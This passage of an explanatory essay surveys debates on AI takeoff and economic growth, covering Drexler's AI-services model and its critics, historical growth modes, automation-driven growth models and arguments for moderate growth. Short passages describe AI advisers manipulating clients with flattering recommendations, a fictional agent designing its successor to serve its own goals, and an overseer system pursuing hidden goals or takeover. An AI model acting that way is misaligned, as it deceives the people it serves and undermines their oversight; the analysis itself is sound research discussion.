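### What people would still decide

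In the ten-task example, each round takes at least ten days as long as people do the last task. A company in a race might therefore want to remove people altogether. Drexler answers that people can control research without taking part in it. They can guide it by setting objectives and judging results, and monitor it by watching what the systems produce and how they use resources. They can do both while the next round is running.

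This removes the delay, but reviews then lag behind development. If a round takes one day and a careful review takes ten, the technology is ten versions old by the time its review is finished. Drexler considers the lag tolerable because a new algorithm has no direct effect on the world until someone applies it. In *AI 2027*, however, the problem begins during the research itself, when Agent-4 designs its successor to serve its own goals.

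Unlike basic AI technology, applications affect people directly, and Drexler expects many of them to need repeated trials with extensive human involvement. On his account, then, the basic technology could improve at machine speed while hospitals, builders and water companies adopt it at a human pace. An intelligence explosion with no agent in charge might therefore happen, at least for a while, without an economic phase shift.

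Drexler expects people to keep the most important decisions as well. He grants that competition will push armies and traders to let AI control missiles and fast trades, where a delay means losing. But strategy is made more slowly. American nuclear strategy provides for a response within minutes, yet governments have revised the strategy itself over decades. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also offer a person excellent options to choose from.

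The adviser might manipulate that choice. Suppose that one plan would earn a company $10 million and the board has a 50 percent chance of accepting it, while a more flattering plan would earn $7 million and has a 90 percent chance. An adviser optimised for results will recommend the flattering plan, which brings in $6.3 million on average, compared with $5 million for the other. Drexler proposes to judge advice by what it would achieve if the client accepted it. The first plan then scores higher, so the adviser gains nothing from flattery. He concedes that competition may still favour advisers that tell clients what they want to hear.

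Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on CAIS* (comprehensive AI services), doubts that even honest advice would leave people in charge. If a chief executive can't improve on the strategy one AI system recommends or on the way another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep paying the executive. It might merge its systems into one and tell it to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. A company could also keep its chief executive but have them approve whatever the system proposes, so that their authority would be only formal.

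### One system or many

Shah thinks the history of deep learning counts against separate services. In computer vision and language processing, systems that learned a whole task at once overtook systems that researchers built from structured parts. He expects services to arrive before a single general agent because structured systems need less computing power, but he expects the single agent to do better at most tasks once someone can build it.

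Drexler replied by email that agents only look more integrated and efficient because people imagine them as boxes and forget the machinery inside. His reply answers the claim that one system would be simpler, but not the evidence that training everything together often works better. Shah thinks integrated systems might still specialise in limited tasks and never search for long-term plans, which is compatible with part of Drexler's view.

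Ngo argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent. When he wrote his comments on Drexler's ideas, for example, he kept an overall impression of the ideas in mind, revised it as he went, and drew on a wide range of background knowledge. He doesn't see how one service could understand the ideas and then pass that understanding to another service that writes the essay. People also use the same mental faculties for most of their tasks, and if services need shared faculties too, merging the services may be more efficient.

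Something must also decide how to combine the services. If the water company asked for less leakage over the next ten years, an overseer would have to commission services, watch the results and adjust its plan throughout that time. Such a system would need to understand the world broadly and plan very far ahead, and Ngo fears that it could use the other services to pursue goals of its own. He guesses that Drexler would divide the overseer into limited services as well, but then it would have to compete with undivided overseers.

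Another objection is that an algorithm that could learn any task would make separate services pointless, because developers might train one system on everything. John Maxwell, another commenter on Shah's summary, answered that generality and goals are separate properties. Developers could use the same algorithm in every service, and a translation service would still only translate. Shah mostly agreed, but thought someone would build a general agent anyway, because doing so would still bring economic gains.

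In his 2018 talk, Drexler said he found it very plausible that researchers would discover general learning algorithms, but he asked what anyone would train a universal system to do. He couldn't see how organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots could form one task with one measure of success. Predicting the next piece of text has since turned out to be much of the answer. Individual language models trained on that single task have learned a good deal of chemistry and Greek, though the task is much less useful for teaching a robot to play tennis.

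Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, found Drexler's picture plausible and compared services to physical machines. The human body can run, lift and fight, but engineers build separate cars, cranes and guns because each works better that way. He had three doubts. Some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from and seem to need common sense. Agents might also be easier to produce than services if developers train systems in simulated worlds, through a process like human evolution. Thinking well may also involve choosing what to read and which part of a problem to work on first, which is a kind of agency.

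Drexler answers the first doubt by saying that a system can have common sense and still provide a service, and language models support this fairly well. The last doubt has held up better. A coding agent chooses its own information when it decides which files to read and which tests to run, and it could hardly fix a large program otherwise.

Drexler expects developers to automate every part of AI research, step by step, and calls this the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. His model has no self-improving agent, but the technology as a whole can improve as fast as it does in the classic story about one. Alexander also understated this view when he wrote that superintelligent services "would not self-improve", and that automating all of AI research would be an odd project and nobody's first choice.

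These critics mostly agree with Drexler that AI services will come first, but disagree with him about what happens next. Ngo broadly accepts that AI services will replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before a single system outperforms humans at nearly everything. He thinks this could transform society before AI poses the dangers described in the classic scenarios. If so, rapid economic change could arrive before a superintelligent agent does, even if the agent eventually outcompetes the services.

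### What language models changed

OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report appeared. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, keeps much of his account but faults it for neglecting foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to many uses. The report gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. In practice, one model can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, and general models have displaced many narrow systems.

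Drexler has accepted much of this. After GPT-4 appeared, he wrote that he had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, and that a general model weakened, but did not defeat, his argument that a unified agent would be needlessly complex. He also granted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that someone would probably build them. The fact that language models have no fixed goals did not reassure him, since a model that can imitate any kind of person can also imitate an agent that wants to take over the world.

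But Drexler thought his broader view was still right. General ability makes specialisation easier, because a developer can turn one model into many services with extra training or written instructions. Companies now sell general models in much this way. A coding agent in 2026 can discuss ancient Greek, but customers still give it limited tasks. Developers have also sped up AI research without first building an autonomous superintelligent agent, as he said they could.

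Drexler's case for safety has held up less well, because what limits a system has changed. The translation system in his report can't design a rocket, whatever anyone asks of it. A general model used as a translator might be able to help with the rocket, and only its instructions, its further training and its access to other systems keep it to translation. Someone can change the instructions in a minute. Developers also now build task agents much as Dai described, by connecting a planner to tools and the internet. Services did come first, but the step from a service to an agent has turned out to be much smaller than Drexler expected in 2019, so defenders may have less time to use the services before the agents arrive.

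## The view that the whole economy speeds up

Drexler's argument is mainly about AI technology, which he thinks could improve quickly while hospitals and water companies adopt it at a human pace. Other writers expect the whole economy to speed up, without any one system or company causing it. They think AI will take over so much of the work people now do that research, industry and output will all grow many times faster. They argue partly from history, since growth rates have jumped before, and partly from the equations economists use to explain growth.

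### Growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) treats economic history as a short series of growth modes, long periods in which output grows at a roughly constant rate. Hanson fitted this model to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. Most came from DeLong, who inferred early output from population estimates. For comparison, Hanson added the growth of the largest animal brains before humans existed. In his preferred fit, each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before.

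| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

Hanson thought the world economy, which then doubled about every 15 years, was heading for a doubling time of 6.3 years, a pace it has never reached. He combined each pair of growth modes with the formula (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*), where *x* and *y* are the contributions of the old and new modes. A large *a* makes the economy switch suddenly, and an *a* near zero makes the change very gradual. The best-fitting *a* was 2.4 for the transition to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry. Hanson explains the difference by saying that farming competed with hunting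 for land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry, and industry in turn improved farming.

Hanson then estimated that if another mode arrived and the speed-up matched one of the three in the table, world output would double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. If such a mode first became noticeable in 2041, by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. He thought a new mode was likely within a century, though he was less sure of the timing than of the speed. He was more cautious in the December 2000 version, where he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

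Three ratios are very little evidence, and only two of them compare one economy with another. The third compares an economy with the evolution of brains. The result also depends on how Hanson combined the modes. When he added four exponential curves, the average error was 1.8 percent instead of 1.7, but the industrial era split into two modes, with doubling times of 58 and 15 years. The past ratios then give a next doubling time of between 18 days and 4 years.

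Hanson tested both fits on data that stopped in 1900. The four added curves predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred fit predicted 22-fold. The preferred fit has since overestimated growth. If industry overtook the older mode in 2020, the formula puts growth that year halfway between their two rates, so output would double every 12 or 13 years. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, doublings since 1975 have taken 20 years or more.

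Others see one long acceleration in the data, rather than separate modes, and think it has stalled. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* partly supports this reading. It finds that naively extrapolating the long-term trend gives enormous growth this century, but that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind that trend. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had built a model of the same history, thought the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might offer no more insight than a verbal debate.

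The historical record shows that growth can rise by a large factor and stay high. To establish that AI would make this happen again, we also need an account of what causes growth.

### When output can buy workers

One such account explains both the long acceleration and the stall. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, so extra output supported a larger population. A larger population had more ideas, which raised output further. This feedback loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, because extra output no longer led to more workers. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that AI could restore the loop, because companies can spend their earnings on more AI workers. They acknowledge that some economists think institutions matter more than population, and treat this as a reason for less confidence.

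A standard production function shows what difference this would make:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^0.7 × *K*^0.3

Here *Y* is output, *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, and *A* is the level of technology. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 23 percent (2 to the power 0.3 is 1.23), because the same workers can't make full use of twice as many machines. Doubling labour and capital together doubles output.

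Suppose an economy has 100 workers, 100 machines and an output of 100 units a year. It saves a fifth of its output, a machine costs one unit of output, nothing wears out and technology never improves. If the number of workers is fixed, all the savings go into machines. But if an AI worker also costs one unit and can do any job a person can, the economy can split its savings equally between machines and AI workers.

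| Year | Output with 100 workers | Output when AI workers are for sale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 106 | 110 |
| 10 | 145 | 259 |
| 20 | 176 | 673 |

With a fixed workforce, growth drops from almost 6 percent in the first year to less than 2 percent in the twentieth. With AI workers, growth stays at 10 percent indefinitely, even without new ideas.

A real economy's growth rate would depend heavily on the cost of an AI worker. Erdil and Besiroglu put the hardware cost at about $15,000, based on one estimate of how much computation a human brain does and on computing prices when they wrote. Using American figures for capital and labour, they find that output would grow by 30 percent a year, their threshold for "explosive" growth, if people saved about a fifth of that output. Western countries have often saved that much. A delay of a few years between investment and results lowers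 the growth rate only slightly.

The $15,000 figure assumes that AI software is as efficient as the brain. If one AI worker needed ten times as much hardware, the same formula would give growth of about 6 percent, which would still be fast for a rich country but not a phase shift.

Hanson also has a growth model of this kind. In it, expensive machines first take the jobs where they have the greatest advantage over people, then take most of the others as computing gets cheaper. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, growth in that model rises from 4.3 percent a year to about 40 percent, roughly the rate at which computing was improving. Output would then double about every two years, compared with every two weeks in Hanson's historical extrapolation. Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed a wide range of such models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and found that full automation of production,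 which lets machines make more machines, consistently has a dramatic effect on growth.

Automation could also cause a burst of growth that doesn't last. If AI took over many jobs within ten years and made output ten times as large, growth would average 26 percent a year over that decade. Once AI had taken over all the jobs it could do, growth might fall back. Erdil and Besiroglu count such a surge as a separate route to explosive growth, but it wouldn't be an economic phase shift, because a phase shift has to last.

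### When ideas get harder to find

New ideas can turn fast growth into accelerating growth. Economists often describe the production of ideas like this:

growth rate of *A* = constant × *S*^λ × *A*^(−φ)

*S* is research effort. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. Typical estimates for the American economy are 0.75 for λ and 2.4 for φ.

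Technology grows at a steady rate only if research effort rises just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research. Technology's growth rate is then λ/φ times that of research effort. With these estimates, if research effort grows 4 percent a year, technology grows about 1.25 percent a year. Richer countries can move people into research for a while, but in the long run the number of researchers can't grow faster than the population.

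If AI can do research, people can also spend output on research. Suppose that output rises by 10 percent, and that people spend the increase on machines, AI workers and AI researchers in the usual proportions. The additional machines and workers raise output by 10 percent. The additional research eventually raises technology by 3.2 percent, since Erdil and Besiroglu put λ/φ at about 0.32. Together, these raise output by a further 13 percent. Spending that increase in the same way raises output by about another 17 percent, so growth accelerates.

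More machines and AI workers might raise output by less than this because something else, such as land, is fixed. Let *b* be the percentage rise in output when both increase by 1 percent. Growth accelerates if

λ/φ + *b* > 1

so *b* has to be above 0.68. If *b* is 0.6, a 10 percent rise in output leads to a further rise of only 9.2 percent, and the boom gradually fades. Ideas can therefore keep getting harder to find while growth speeds up, provided that output buys research effort fast enough.

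Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones similarly conclude, in a paper that Erdil and Besiroglu summarise, that AI that automates research can raise the growth rate or even produce a singularity, which to economists means infinite output in a finite time. But a few essential tasks that resist automation can keep growth modest even when machines do nearly everything else. This is the main reason many economists expect much less from AI.

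These equations treat technology as one thing, although better software and better batteries come from different kinds of research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) instead models a network of research fields to study when growth in the whole network accelerates.

Links between feedback loops can make progress accelerate even when no single loop could sustain the acceleration. In a made-up example, a 10 percent improvement in software speeds up software research enough to yield another 7 percent, then 4.9 percent, and the gains die out. But if better software also helps engineers design better chips, and those chips add 4 percentage points to the first round of software gains, each 10 percent improvement leads to another 11 percent and progress accelerates. The economy adds another loop, since higher output pays for more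 research in every field.

In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which modeled output becomes infinite. Real output can't become infinite, so some physical limit must take over by then. Bottlenecks don't prevent the singularity if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. Software research could therefore set off explosive growth while people still did nearly all the other work, but only if the links between fields are as strong as the model assumes.

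Some related estimates concern AI progress alone. In *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates the chance that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself. It gives about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. The chip production loop has the highest estimate, but it needs the most factories and is also likely to be the slowest. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models only the software loop. The loop's speed in the model depends on how much automation speeds up research at the start, how quickly returns diminish, and how close software already is to its physical limits.

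### A century of technology in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) divides the speed-up into two stages. In a "technology explosion", AI systems doing research make as much progress within a decade as was made in the last hundred years. In an "industrial explosion", robots and automated factories then build more robots and factories.

They calculate that making a century of progress in a decade would require about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. Because researchers duplicate work, progressing ten times as fast requires 21.5 times the effort (10 to the power 1/0.75). Ideas also get harder to find ten times as quickly, so effort then has to grow by 40 percent a year instead of 4 percent, which multiplies it by another 29 over ten years. Multiplying the two factors gives about 620.

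MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could supply far more than this. They estimate that AI research effort is growing 25-fold a year. In their conservative scenario, growth slows to fivefold a year once AI matches human researchers, partly because limits on electrical power rule out larger training runs. Effort still rises ten-million-fold in a decade, enough for more than 300 years of progress at the usual pace. In their aggressive scenario, effort keeps growing 25-fold a year and rises about a hundred-trillion-fold in the same period.

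The 25-fold figure is a tenfold annual rise in the effective computing power used to train the best models, multiplied by a 2.5-fold rise in the computing power available to run them. Multiplying them assumes that a model trained with ten times the effective computing power does ten times as much research, which is hard to check. But the conservative scenario provides more than 10,000 times the effort that the calculation requires, which leaves a lot of room for error.

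A more serious difficulty is that research also needs laboratories, equipment and time. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that if these don't increase at all, the initial jump in AI effort has to be 3.7 times as large, and effort has to grow 43 percent faster afterwards. Abundant AI labour could easily supply that much effort. It would help much less, though, if researchers ran out of work they could do in parallel and had to wait for one experiment before starting the next. In a version of the model that allows for this, ten million times the effort raises technological growth to 19.6 percent a year, only a little above the 15 percent that would count as a tenfold speed-up. That version also leaves out the fact that ideas get harder to find, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that the case is no longer clear when this is included.

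They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, because fields can advance at very different speeds. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance quickly even if drug trials and particle physics remain slow. AI could also spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on planning each experiment and analysing the results. This argument is persuasive about knowledge but less so about economic output, because a century of progress in mathematics would not by itself produce more food or housing.

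### Factories that build factories

The industrial explosion would directly increase physical output. Today, a company that buys more machines eventually runs out of people to operate them. If AI provided the guidance and robots did the manual work, machines could mine materials, make parts and assemble more machines without more human workers.

A high-tech factory now takes one to three years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in ten months. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine automated factories that each produce another factory in two years. If three quarters of them build factories while the rest make other goods, the number of factories grows by 75 percent every two years and doubles about every two and a half. Robots could also work around the clock, roughly five times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week.

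MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that industrial output, at its fastest, will double every few years or even every few months. They add that faster growth may be physically possible, since some living things reproduce within days or weeks. Hanson's preferred doubling time of about two weeks would require reproduction speeds like these, since even the Shanghai factory took around 20 times as long to build.

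Robots would have to become much cheaper first. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 percent each time total production has doubled. If humanoid robots followed the same pattern, they would be about 97.5 percent cheaper once total production had grown 100,000-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

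They predict rapid growth in physical production, but warn that official output figures could rise more slowly. When one sector becomes extremely productive, people often spend a smaller share of their income on it. Farming once employed a large part of the American workforce and now produces less than 1 percent of the country's output. An industrial explosion could therefore cover deserts with solar panels before measured output doubled within a single year.

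### Christiano and Yudkowsky on weaker AI

Christiano thinks much of the economic speed-up will happen before a superintelligence exists, whereas in the classic account of takeoff none of it does. He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that would already make the economy grow almost as fast. The same reasoning applies to the system before it, and so on back to the present, so growth would pass through 30 percent a year before it reached 3,000 percent. A superintelligence would appear in a world that weaker systems had already transformed, which is why Christiano says that a "slow" takeoff means AI has a larger effect sooner.

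Christiano expects this partly because many developers are working to make AI useful, and the usefulness of something many people are trying to improve is more likely to rise steadily than to jump. He thinks the gap between chimpanzees and humans is weak evidence for a jump in AI, because natural selection did not aim at engineering ability the way developers aim at usefulness.

In September 2021, Yudkowsky went through this argument line by line. He agreed that every advance has forerunners and that people can find them in hindsight, but he denied that a forerunner with 95 percent of the technology has even 10 percent of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain, but they don't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also couldn't think of an earlier company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon.

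He also thought that bureaucracy would keep weaker AI out of much of the economy. People could already design a vaccine in a day, and bureaucracy caused the rest of the delay, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change very little. Officials might still refuse to allow an AI on the road even if it could drive a car. He therefore expected world output to stay close to its trend until an AI was capable enough to get around such obstacles.

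At each stage in the history of language models, a weaker version came before the stronger one and people had time to use it, which fits the first half of Christiano's argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the best models of 2019 as barely coherent. By early 2023 the best models could answer questions fluently, but they did little better than guessing on a hard science test. Two years later the best models outscored experts with doctorates on the same test.

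Yudkowsky's point about obstacles has more force against the second half of the argument, which is about what those people achieve with it. Benchmark scores can rise quickly while hospitals and regulators work as they did before. Christiano's prediction requires AI to spread through much of the economy before the next, far more capable systems arrive, so it could fail even if AI improves smoothly, because companies can't keep up. But Yudkowsky's examples mostly concern heavily regulated activities, and weaker AI could add a lot to growth through software, design and research, where companies need much less permission.

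### Forecasts

People who work on AI or study its economics have made several forecasts of faster economic growth or technological progress. The broadest comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which surveyed AI researchers about the claim that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years.

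| Who | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | 1998, revised 2000 | A new growth mode is likely within a century, with output perhaps doubling every two weeks |
| Davidson, according to Erdil and Besiroglu | 2021 | 30 percent chance that growth exceeds 30 percent a year this century, given sufficiently advanced AI |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2023 | About even odds of widespread automation followed by growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2100 |
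| Researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 2024 | Median answer of 41–60 percent that the claim of a tenfold speed-up is broadly correct |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 2025 | A century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not once AI matches human researchers |
| Davidson and Houlden | 2025 | 60 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion fits more than three years of AI progress into one |

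Only the first three forecasts are about output. The others are about technology or AI itself, and most of them apply only if AI can already do the work of human researchers. Someone could agree with the last three and still expect ordinary economic growth for decades, if they think such AI is far off or its discoveries will spread slowly.

The AI researchers were also less convinced than their answer to that one question suggests. Across all three of the survey's questions on the subject, the median participant did not expect a rapid acceleration but thought it was a serious possibility. The median answer on the tenfold speed-up has stayed in the same band since 2016, even though AI has changed enormously. Respondents may be judging the logic of the argument more than the evidence from recent systems.

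### A substitute for labour

In the production function, *L* measures how much work gets done. A bookkeeping system that closes a firm's accounts and then stops adds to *L*, and so does a robot that fits wheels to cars, though neither needs goals of its own. Growth depends on whether AI can do most kinds of work, whether it costs little compared with what it produces, and whether people can make more of it.

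Growth might accelerate even if AI doesn't do all the work. Suppose that human and AI labour combine in the same way as labour and capital do in the equation. Growth then accelerates if the exponents of the inputs that output can buy add up to more than 0.68. Capital contributes 0.3, so AI has to contribute more than 0.38 of labour's 0.7, or about 54 percent of all labour. People could still do the remaining 46 percent, including deciding what to make and which research to pursue. AI's required share would be higher if human work were harder to replace than the equation assumes.

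But tools in the strict sense, where a person decides each step, would probably not be enough. Better AI makes that person more productive, but the number of people still limits how much gets done. Buying a thousand more copies adds little when nobody is free to use them. To replace workers, AI has to carry an assignment through to the end, so this view requires at least task agents.

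## The view that very capable AI leaves growth moderate

An AI system that can do a worker's job raises output only once somebody uses it, and even then the work that AI can't do may hold output back. Many economists therefore expect moderate growth even from extremely capable AI. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) make the strongest recent version of this argument in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* They accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 percent is a much more reasonable baseline. They call the uncertainty enormous and make no claim about the economy of 2080 or 2100.

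Moll and Imas suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. If people become twice as rich, growth averages 4.7 percent a year. If they become ten times as rich, it averages 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that pace would make them a hundred times as rich as today. Growth would also take time to build up. If it stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, it would have to average 6.1 percent over the next ten for people to be twice as rich by the end.

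At 4 to 5 percent annual growth, output would double every 14 to 18 years, compared with every 35 years at 2 percent. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but it falls short of the many-fold rise that would count as an economic phase shift. Thinking about income levels is a good check on careless forecasts, but it can't settle the question, because people judge which levels are plausible from the slow growth they have lived through, and the dispute is about whether that growth is still a good guide.

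Moll and Imas agree that a textbook growth model produces an explosion once machines can replace labour. They doubt that the real economy will meet five conditions, all of which they think double-digit growth requires:

1. AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things it automates.
3. Firms invest in the extra output, and somebody buys it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much of the economy's value.
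5. AI automates research, and technology then grows explosively.

The five conditions are not independent, since AI that could automate research would also make it easier to automate everything else. If each had a 70 percent chance, the chance of all five holding would therefore be higher than the 17 percent expected for independent conditions. The fifth may not be necessary, because in the example economy where output can buy AI workers, growth stays at 10 percent although technology never improves.

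### From capability to use

The best-known case for slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy. Better methods can appear within months, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the spread of products to take decades because it depends on how quickly people and organisations change the way they work.

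Electricity is the usual precedent for slow adoption. Only half of factories and homes used it in the 1920s, some four decades after the first central power stations opened in New York and London, as the economist Daron Acemoglu points out in an essay that Inc. Russia summarised in October 2026. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, estimates that it took about 50 years to spread.

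In 2024, Acemoglu estimated that by the end of the 2020s AI would be able to do simple office and cognitive tasks that make up about 20 percent of work in the American economy. He expected adoption to be slow, with firms automating about a quarter of that work within ten years, or 5 percent of all work, and raising GDP by about 1.5 percent. AI models have since improved faster than he expected, but he has kept the estimate because few applications are easy to adopt and also change how firms produce things.

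The formula behind such estimates multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the average cost saving on that work. If AI affects 5 percent of work and saves 14 percent of its cost, productivity rises by 0.7 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year, the figure that *AI's phony war?*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, attributes to Acemoglu. GDP rises somewhat more because firms also invest more. If AI affected 40 percent of work and saved 30 percent of its cost, productivity would rise by 12 percent. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's paper with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula with different inputs and reached a very different conclusion.

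The formula also covers only work that people already do. The economist Tyler Cowen objects in Hindustan Times' *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists* that the gains look small because Acemoglu's model assumes AI won't do anything new. Much of the value of electricity came from products such as refrigerators and radios, which nobody in 1881 could have counted as savings on existing tasks.

Law and regulation can slow adoption too. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who has reason to be optimistic about AI, told a Federal Reserve conference in November 2026 that its economic impact would disappoint both utopians and doomers. According to the Cato Institute's *Marc Andreessen’s Comments Make the Case for a Rules-Based Fed*, he contrasts fast sectors, such as consumer electronics and media, with slow ones, such as health care, education and housing, where government policies delay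 new technology and keep prices high. A service that waits for a hospital's approval will not get around such obstacles, though an autonomous agent might.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that greater intelligence may not help much with many tasks. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections, because chance limits how well anyone can do. The economics blogger Noah Smith quotes this prediction on Noahpinion and takes the idea seriously, but notes that people could still add AI workers far faster than human ones. This considerably weakens the argument as an objection to fast growth, which requires a great many cheap workers but doesn't require them to be brilliant.

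Those workers do have to be reliable. Acemoglu has used Dragon, a speech-recognition program, since 1997. One version claimed 99 percent accuracy, but the errors could change the meaning of a sentence, so he had to reread every letter. At 99 percent accuracy per word, a 200-word letter has only a 13 percent chance of being free of errors. At 99.99 percent, the chance is 98 percent, and he could probably send the letter unread. A gain of about one percentage point in accuracy would therefore change the program's economic role, because a person would no longer need to check its work.

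Thresholds like this are central to the Google DeepMind Institute's *The Economics of Intelligence* (October 2026), which ties economic transformation to thresholds in both the competence of single agents and their ability to coordinate. Competence alone would not be enough to build a hospital, for example, because a thousand excellent agents might still order the same steel twice or each wait for another to finish. If transformation depends on thresholds, AI could improve for years with little effect on growth and then have a large effect quite suddenly.

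### One slow task

Even fast adoption might raise growth only moderately if some work remains slow. Suppose that output is the harmonic mean of two equally important tasks:

*Y* = 2 / (1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂)

At a software company, *x*₁ might be the amount of code people write and *x*₂ the amount of testing they do with customers. If both equal 1, output is 1. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, output rises to 1.82, and at a hundred times as fast, it rises to 1.98. Even infinitely fast coding would raise output only to 2, because testing would still take as long as before.

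In economists' terms, the elasticity of substitution between the tasks is 0.5, a common assumption in models of automation. This means that more of one task makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. The result also assumes that the programmers don't help with the testing. If the programmers were half the staff and all switched to testing, *x*₂ would double and output would reach 4.

The same formula applies to an economy with many equally important tasks. The table shows how much output rises if AI gradually takes over some of these tasks and eventually does them at unlimited speed, and the average growth rate this implies over 15 years. It leaves out new investment and better technology for the tasks that people still do.

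| Share of tasks automated | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times (2.4% a year) | 2 times (4.9% a year) |
| 50% | 2 times (4.7% a year) | 4 times (9.7% a year) |
| 80% | 5 times (11.3% a year) | 25 times (23.9% a year) |
| 90% | 10 times (16.6% a year) | 100 times (35.9% a year) |

Growth of 4 to 5 percent is therefore consistent with AI taking over between a third and a half of all work by the early 2040s. Double-digit growth requires AI to take over more than half, even if every displaced worker finds something useful to do. Growth falls back once there are no new tasks for AI to take over.

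In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use past automation in the United States to estimate how much such "weak links" limit growth. They find that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. Automation has therefore helped mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. But the tasks left to people hold back total output, so growth accelerates very slowly. In a January version of the paper, which warned that the numbers would change, the acceleration raised output by only 4 percent by 2040 and 19 percent by 2060.

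### Spending moves to whatever stays scarce

Whatever AI makes cheap and plentiful would probably take up a smaller share of people's budgets, as farm products did, and this would reduce its effect on growth. Trammell's *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* explains that statisticians calculate real growth as an average of the growth in each good, weighted by spending on it.

In the two-task example, people at first spend half their money on each task. Suppose that AI increases output of the first task by 30 percent a year, while output of the second grows by 2 percent. Total growth is then 16 percent. After nine or ten years, output of the first task is ten times that of the second, and its price has fallen so far that it accounts for only 9 percent of spending. Growth has dropped to about 4.5 percent. When the ratio reaches a hundred, growth is 2.3 percent, although output of the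 first task is still growing by 30 percent a year.

Moll and Imas's second condition therefore concerns spending. People may keep wanting things that AI can't fully produce, including the output of messy jobs, goods that need scarce physical inputs, and what Imas calls relational goods. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas defines these as goods and services whose value is inseparable from the human who provided them. He expects workers to move into this part of the economy, much as 40 percent of the American workforce once moved from farms to factories and offices.

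How much this slows growth depends on people's tastes. If most patients are as happy with a robot nurse as with a human one, nursing doesn't stay scarce. Some people will surely pay for a human teacher or a handmade table, but the argument only works if they spend most of their income that way, and nobody knows whether they would. Physical inputs are a firmer limit because they don't depend on taste. Land in the centre of London would stay scarce even if robots made houses very cheap to build.

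### Buyers, cyberattacks and research

Workers who lose their wages also can't buy what the machines make. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas imagines an island where 100 workers catch fish and harvest coconuts with nets and ladders that belong to 10 owners. If machines took over the work, the owners could have far more fish than before but could eat only a few of them. Firms that expected such weak demand might not build the machines.

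The income from the extra output would still go to somebody. The owners could spend it on new kinds of goods or on more machines, and a government could tax them and give the money to everyone else. Weak demand could slow growth badly for some years, but it would hold growth down permanently only if owners ran out of things they wanted and governments did nothing in response.

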